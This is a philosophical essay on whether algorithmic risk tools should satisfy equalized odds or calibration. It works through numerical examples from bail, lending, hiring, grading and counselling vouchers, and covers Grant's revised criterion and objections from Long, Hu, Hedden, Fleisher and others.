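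This can happen even if the court is neither prejudiced nor careless. Suppose that its rule also detains 90 high-risk defendants in the first group and 30 in the second. Then three quarters of the people it detains in each group are high-risk (90 of 120 and 30 of 40), so lacking a job and an address is equally good evidence of high risk in both. Unlike the gap in the infra-marginality example, this one doesn't disappear when we stop counting people as errors because of what they happened to do later, since all 40 of the low-risk defendants whom the court detains were below the threshold on the day of the hearing.

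This is the most persuasive part of Grant's case, because it describes a recognisable injustice that remains even when the evidence is read accurately. But it covers only some of the effects of poverty. If growing up without opportunities makes someone more likely to commit crimes, their objective chance of reoffending may be above the threshold. In that case, a court that detains them makes no error in Grant's sense, and any injustice was done by whoever denied them those opportunities.

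### Whose complaint is it?

The 30 defendants and the 10 can all complain that the court got them wrong, so defenders of equalized odds need to say what further complaint the 30 have. In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Stewart gives an example. Three black defendants each get a score of 2/3, and two of them reoffend. Three white defendants each get a score of 1/3, and one of them reoffends. The scores are calibrated, but the black defendant who doesn't reoffend had twice the score of the white defendants who don't, and Stewart suggests that this could be the basis for a complaint. On Grant's view, that would depend on the defendant's actual risk, because the score was correct if the risk was 2/3.

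Lily Hu raises a more general difficulty in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). Everyone belongs to many groups, and the statistics for one of them may be a poor guide to a particular member. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. To assign a probability to an individual case, we have to decide which of its many classes is relevant. Hu's main target is the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for people of different races, but Hu thinks the problem affects every attempt to get from group statistics to fairness for individuals. Eva's remark about treating white applicants as safer than black applicants is one of Hu's examples. An algorithm scores individuals, and we can't infer from a fact about the average black applicant whether it was unfair to any particular one.

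The bank with two zip codes refuses 67 percent of qualified black applicants, but the 20 who live in the richer zip code have no risk of refusal. The 10 qualified white applicants in the poorer zip code are certain to be refused, although the bank refuses only 11 percent of qualified white applicants overall. Grant's group rates are averages of individual chances, so he doesn't have to guess an individual's risk from the group's. Hu, following the philosopher Alan Hájek, holds that the reference class problem still arises for any interpretation of probability that is meant to guide decisions. Even if Grant is right about the chances, he still has to explain why the average for a racial group should matter to someone whose own chance is different.

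Stewart's results suggest one way to connect the two. An algorithm satisfies equalized odds for every possible grouping of people only if it gives the same score to everyone who is alike in the predicted property. For Grant's version, this would mean that all qualified people have the same chance of being misclassified. Equality between races would then be a step towards treating like cases alike. Stewart doesn't think such ideals can prove that a criterion is necessary, and treats them as one consideration among others.

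### Possible foundations

Di Bello and O'Neil (2020), in *Profile evidence, fairness, and the risks of mistaken convictions*, ask why it is objectionable to convict someone partly because they fit a statistical profile of offenders, even if the correlations are reliable and the jury has no prejudice. They answer that each innocent defendant has a right, which they call equal protection, not to be exposed to a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants who face similar charges. Profile evidence puts an innocent person who fits the profile at higher risk than one who doesn't, before anyone has looked at what happened in their case. Di Bello and O'Neil argue that eyewitness testimony, physical traces and evidence of motive don't violate the right.

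Under this principle, the 30 defendants can also complain that their poverty exposed more of them to a mistake, even though they were qualified for release, just like the low-risk people in the other group. Grant credits Di Bello and O'Neil with recognizing the point about trials and reports their principle, but he doesn't adopt it as the foundation of equalized odds.

Even if the argument from equal protection succeeds, it supports only half of Grant's criterion. Equal protection is a right of the innocent, but equalized odds also requires equal error rates among the unqualified, who in this case are the guilty. It is less clear that a guilty defendant is wronged when guilty people from another group escape conviction more often. The defendant may be wronged if leniency is a benefit that the court ought to distribute evenly, but this needs a separate argument.

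*Fair equality of chances* could supply a reason why unequal errors wrong people. Its principle is that people who are equal in whatever justifies an advantage should have equal expectations of it. Applied to the standard criterion, this left open whether the outcome justifies the decision or the decision justifies the outcome. Grant's revision makes the choice easier, since a qualification is by definition what justifies the treatment. If qualification is the justification and the decision is the advantage, the principle requires equal error rates across groups, both among the qualified and among the unqualified. But the principle is so close to the criterion that someone who doubts one will probably doubt the other.

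Grant refers readers to Clinton Castro's *What's Wrong with Machine Bias* (2019) for one proposal about the foundations. Castro holds that the judgments of algorithms used in bail, parole and sentencing decisions reproduce patterns of wrongful discrimination. Grant also cites Castro for a possible explanation of why unequal errors seem worse when they fall on a marginalized group. Grant presents Castro's argument as one option and doesn't endorse it. The argument concerns predictions of reoffending, so it would have to be extended before it could support a requirement on lenders and employers.

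In later work, Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl raise a different possible complaint about risk tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites them on whether statistical information is the right sort of basis for decisions about crime and reoffending. If it isn't, a defendant could object to a tool even if its error rates were equal and it had classified the defendant correctly.

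## What the requirement costs and which objections remain

An institution that equalises its error rates usually has to give up calibration, and Grant accepts that this conflict survives his revision.

### The conflict with calibration

Suppose a court sees 100 defendants from each of two groups. Fifty in the first group and 20 in the second are high-risk, meaning that their risk is above the right threshold for detention. In each group, the court misjudges 20 percent of the high-risk defendants and 20 percent of the low-risk defendants, so it satisfies revised equalized odds. It detains 40 high-risk and 10 low-risk people from the first group, and 16 of each from the second. So 80 percent of the people detained from the first group are high-risk, compared with only 50 percent of those detained from the second.

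This follows from the arithmetic of error rates. If b is the share of a group that is high-risk, then the share of its detainees who are high-risk is

b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR],

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If the groups have the same error rates and different values of b, the result differs too, unless the court never detains a low-risk person or never detains a high-risk one. Grant says the conflict arises for both categorical and dispositional qualifications. It disappears if the court makes no mistakes about who qualifies, but real courts make them.

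Grant also notes that calibration can require racial profiling. Suppose a court knows only whether each defendant has been arrested before. Among those with an earlier arrest, 60 percent of one racial group are high-risk, compared with 40 percent of another. A tool that ignores race gives all of them the same score, so it is miscalibrated for at least one group. To be calibrated within both, it has to use race, scoring those in the first group 0.6 and those in the second 0.4. If the court detains everyone who scores above 0.5, it will detain every low-risk defendant with an earlier arrest in the first group and none in the second.

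Equalized odds can also require institutions to consider race. Long points out that a court with calibrated scores and unequal base rates could equalise false positives only by using a different threshold for each race. So neither criterion always lets institutions ignore race.

Long thinks calibration has the better claim because miscalibrated scores distort how an institution weighs its mistakes. On a simple model, a court should detain a defendant if the probability p of reoffending satisfies

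p > (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN),

where the letters now stand for the value of each outcome, not the number of cases. If correct decisions are worth 0, a wrongful release −1 and a wrongful detention −3, the threshold is 3/4. Now suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent risk for white defendants but only 60 percent for black defendants, and the court, unaware of this, detains everyone with an 8. It is in effect detaining black defendants at a lower level of risk, as if wrongly detaining them mattered less. Hedden gives a similar reason for taking calibration seriously in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

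Hu uses the reference class problem to challenge this defence. In Hu's example, a tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and it gives Emily, a white woman of 20, a score of 8. Among people with that score, 80 percent of white people and 80 percent of 20-year-olds have the predicted property, but only 67.5 percent of women and 70 percent of white women of 20 do. It is unclear which of these figures is Emily's probability. Hu argues that if we had a general way of telling which figure was a person's probability, we could look it up directly and would not need calibration to interpret the person's score. This undermines one defence of calibration, though Hu allows that there may be others.

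The political theorist Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, attacks calibration with a hiring example. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the experience a job requires, so 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified but only 20 of 500 female applicants are. A committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified ones, whatever their gender. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. Approval is therefore a much better sign of qualification for men (84 percent of those approved are qualified) than for women (27 percent), yet changing an applicant's gender would make no difference to the decision. Most people would call this committee unbiased. Lippert-Rasmussen asks why a failure of calibration should be unfair in sentencing if it isn't unfair here.

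The hiring committee satisfies Grant's criterion, so the example helps him against anyone who thinks calibration is necessary. But Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think equal error rates are necessary either.

Someone who accepts Grant's argument can still keep part of what calibration offers. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion called Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. This rules out, for example, a tool that overestimates a group by giving all its members scores above the group's base rate. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with standard equalized odds even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Their simplest example has two groups of three people. One person in the first group and two in the second have the predicted property. The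 tool gives a score of 2/3 to everyone who has the property and 1/3 to everyone else. The base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 are within the range of the scores, and the average errors are the same in both groups. Spanning is easy to satisfy, and Nielsen and Stewart don't claim that it is enough for fairness.

### Can anyone check?

Nielsen and Stewart, who sympathise with equalized odds, point out that we never know the objective chance that a particular person will reoffend, if such chances exist at all. They use this to object to Hedden's example, in which coins are labelled with their chances. But it is also a problem for Grant, because his criterion often depends on such chances.

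Grant calls equalized odds an externalist constraint, meaning that whether a procedure satisfies it depends on facts that may be out of reach for the people running it. He accepts that a court could therefore do its best and still be unfair without any way of finding out. He compares this with the philosopher Holly Smith's argument that moral theories which make our duties depend on our own beliefs can't explain why we should gather evidence before acting. Similarly, if fairness depended only on the evidence a court already had, it would be hard to see why fairness should ever require the court to look for more.

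This may answer the complaint that fairness must always be within our reach, but auditors still have a problem. Suppose a court detains 100 people because they have the same record, and the right threshold for detention is a 0.5 risk of reoffending. They might all have a risk of 0.65, or 75 of them might have a risk of 0.8 and the other 25 a risk of 0.2. If the court released them all, we should expect 65 to reoffend in either case. But by Grant's standard, the court made no errors in the first case and 25 in the second. An auditor can't tell from the outcomes alone which case this is.

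More detailed records might separate the 25 from the rest. But in Grant's own example of evidentiary unfairness, poverty makes low-risk people look high-risk on paper, and an auditor with the same records will probably make the same mistakes as the court. The standard criterion has many defects, but ProPublica could test it with arrest records.

Hu's argument suggests a further worry, although Hu doesn't apply it to Grant's revised criterion. If a defendant's risk exists only relative to a group, there may be no fact about whether detaining her is a mistake. Suppose defendants qualify for release if their risk is below 0.75. A defendant named Emily might qualify by the figures for women or for white women of 20, but not by the figures for white people or for 20-year-olds.

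Grant can reply that these figures are frequencies in groups, whereas Emily's chance depends on everything about her situation when the court decides. We may not know that chance, but it doesn't change when we describe her differently. In a deterministic world, however, a complete description of her situation would make the chance either 0 or 1. List and Pivato's account, which Grant cites, allows chances between 0 and 1 in such a world by describing it at a higher level that omits some of the facts. Someone must then decide which level fixes Emily's qualification, and this looks a lot like choosing a reference class. The worry is less serious for categorical qualifications, since a defendant's innocence isn't a probability. But the defendant's chance of being wrongly convicted still is.

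### Students in two sections

Hedden's coin case fails against the revised criterion because the algorithm makes no errors about who qualifies. Long offers a case with such errors. A teacher uses the same rubric to grade 30 papers from each of two sections of a course. Twenty papers in section 1 deserve an A and ten deserve a B, while in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and twenty in section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80 percent of the Bs in each section are correct. But 10 percent of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B (2 of 20), compared with 40 percent in section 2 (4 of 10).

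Filbert, one of the four, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about the inequality, because the teacher would have treated his paper the same way in section 1. Long thinks an inequality between groups gives people a complaint about the procedure only if it gives them reason to wish they had been in the other group.

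Deserving an A is a categorical qualification, so Grant can't say that the apparent errors were only chance outcomes. He might say that the four mistakes were bad luck, so the *expected* error rates could still be equal. But if we stipulate that the expected rates differ, and the rubric is the same for both sections, the likely reason is that more of the A papers in section 2 are hard to tell from B papers. Long puts Filbert's risk of error at 20 percent. Grant could fairly object that this is the chance that a B is a mistake, not the chance that an A paper gets a B. Even so, Filbert's paper would have been just as hard to recognise as an A paper in section 1, so he has no reason to wish he had been there.

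Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, reply that Long and Hedden show only that a fair procedure can have unequal error rates across groups with no social significance, such as sections. This leaves open whether the same is true of races or religions. In Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's version of the case, the students are Buddhists and Muslims. Of the 102 Buddhists who deserve an A, 2 get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who deserve one. In each religion, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct. The unequal error rates look much less innocent here than they do between sections. Grant could restrict his criterion to socially significant groups, but he would then have to explain why their significance matters when the students in section 2 have no complaint.

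The restriction wouldn't help with a related case. In the basic infra-marginality objection, the court knew everyone's exact risk, but here its evidence is slightly unreliable. The right threshold for detention is 0.5. Some low-risk people have a risk of 0.45, and the rest have a risk of 0.10. Whatever their race, the court wrongly flags people at 0.45 for detention 30 percent of the time and never flags people at 0.10. In one racial group, 80 percent of the low-risk people are at 0.45 and 20 percent are at 0.10, and in another the shares are reversed. The court therefore wrongly flags 24 percent of the low-risk people in the first group and 6 percent in the second.

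This is unfair under the revised criterion, although two people with the same risk always face the same chance of a mistake. The infra-marginality problem recurs because each group's average error rate now depends on how many of its members are close to the threshold. Better evidence would shrink the gap. If the court cut its errors at 0.45 from 30 percent to 3 percent, the rates would be 2.4 and 0.6 percent. But it could eliminate the gap only by making no errors near the threshold or by treating the groups differently. For example, if it flagged people at 0.45 in the first group only 7.5 percent of the time, both groups would have a 6 percent error rate, but a person at 0.45 in the second group would be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a person at 0.45 in the first.

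This seems a harder problem for Grant than the original coin case, because every real institution makes mistakes about people near its threshold. He could accept the verdict and say that the first group's qualified members bear an unfair share of the court's mistakes, but the critic doubts that their share is unfair.

### Levelling down, and counselling for men

An institution can also equalise its error rates by making more errors. Suppose a court wrongly detains 30 of 100 low-risk defendants from one group and 10 of 100 from another. If it detains 20 more low-risk people from the second group, the false positive rates will match, but nobody in the first group will be better off and 20 more people will be in jail for no good reason. Long argues that if unequal rates were unfair in themselves, fairness would always give us some reason to make changes like this, but that often it gives us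 none. No one thinks, for example, that the teacher has even a weak reason to mark section 1 down.

Philosophers who value equality often reply to the levelling-down objection that a change can make things fairer in one respect and still be wrong overall. Grant can also say that equal error rates are necessary but not sufficient for fairness, so the court that adds 20 wrongful detentions may be unfair for other reasons. Neither reply shows that the original inequality was unfair, but they show that Grant needn't recommend the extra detentions.

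Clinton Castro describes a case, retold by Fleisher, in which a false positive is a benefit. A court has a limited number of vouchers for anger management counselling and wants to give them to defendants likely to commit violent offences while on bail. Men are much more likely to do so than women. The court uses an accurate but imperfect calibrated system, which wrongly labels low-risk men high-risk more often than it does low-risk women. Most people would see nothing unfair in this, since the purpose is to prevent violence. In a variant, the court lowers the standard for labelling women high-risk so that the false positive rates match. Castro thinks this is unfair to the women whom the court labels high-risk only to balance the figures for men.

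The case is awkward for Grant because some of the men who get vouchers don't qualify for them even by his standard. It mainly tests one half of his criterion, equal error rates among the *unqualified*. A low-risk woman has no claim to a voucher, so she seems to have little to complain about if she doesn't get one. A high-risk woman would have a better complaint if the system denied vouchers to high-risk women more often than to high-risk men. So Grant might do better to require equal error rates only among people who qualify for a benefit or for freedom from a burden, but this would be a weaker claim than his.

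Long raises a similar difficulty about a cash transfer for people at high risk of rearrest. Because the base rate of rearrest is higher for black defendants, equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher threshold for them. Some would then be denied money that equally risky white defendants received. In a note, Grant says he believes the additional objections from Long and others can be answered, but he leaves the answers for another occasion.

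### Weaker views of error rates

Di Bello and colleagues think such cases show that we should ask what causes a person's risk of error. They add a causal test to their principle of equal protection and call the result causal equal protection. The test is whether the person's risk would have changed if their protected characteristic had been different. Being in section 2 had no effect on Filbert's grade, so by this test the teacher did nothing unfair.

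Two of their examples show how the test works. In the first, an algorithm predicts crime from age. Because of who has immigrated, Muslims are younger than Christians in one country and older in another, so the algorithm produces more false positives for Muslims in the first country and for Christians in the second. Religion doesn't affect a person's age, so we hold age fixed when we imagine the person having a different religion, and their risk of a false positive stays the same. In the second example, an algorithm predicts crime from income, and employers discriminate against a minority. Minority status does affect income, so we let income vary. Without the discrimination, members of the minority would probably have earned more and been less likely to be wrongly labelled dangerous. Under the principle, the second algorithm is therefore unfair, but the first is not unfair between religions.

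On the revised criterion, the age-based algorithm could be unfair to Muslims in one country and to Christians in the other, provided the errors concern people who really are low-risk. Loi and colleagues accept a similar verdict, holding that an algorithm biased against the young can also be unfair to an ethnic group with many young members. Causal equal protection avoids that result, but it requires saying what would have happened if someone had been of another race. Di Bello and colleagues acknowledge that this is complicated, since changing a person's race would probably change much else about their life.

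Fleisher makes the more modest proposal that a gap in error rates is evidence of unfairness, much as fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt. The gap can have an innocent explanation, and its absence doesn't prove fairness. The strength of the evidence depends on what else we know. Suppose people use a credit-scoring tool to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair tool should be calibrated, and if base rates differ we should expect its error rates to differ too, so the gap is not evidence of unfairness. But when a court detains people before trial, a higher false positive rate means that a larger share of the harmless members of one group lose their freedom. Fleisher thinks this can be strong enough evidence of unfairness to outweigh the scores' calibration.

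This view easily accommodates the grading and voucher cases, since evidence can mislead. It also explains what is wrong with levelling down. A court that detains more harmless white defendants to equalise the figures has removed the evidence of a problem without fixing it, which Fleisher calls news management. But the view doesn't include an account of what unfairness is, and Fleisher presents it as compatible with many theories of fairness. Even an auditor who accepted Grant's theory would have to use recorded error rates in much the way Fleisher recommends, because they are at best evidence of the errors that Grant's criterion concerns.
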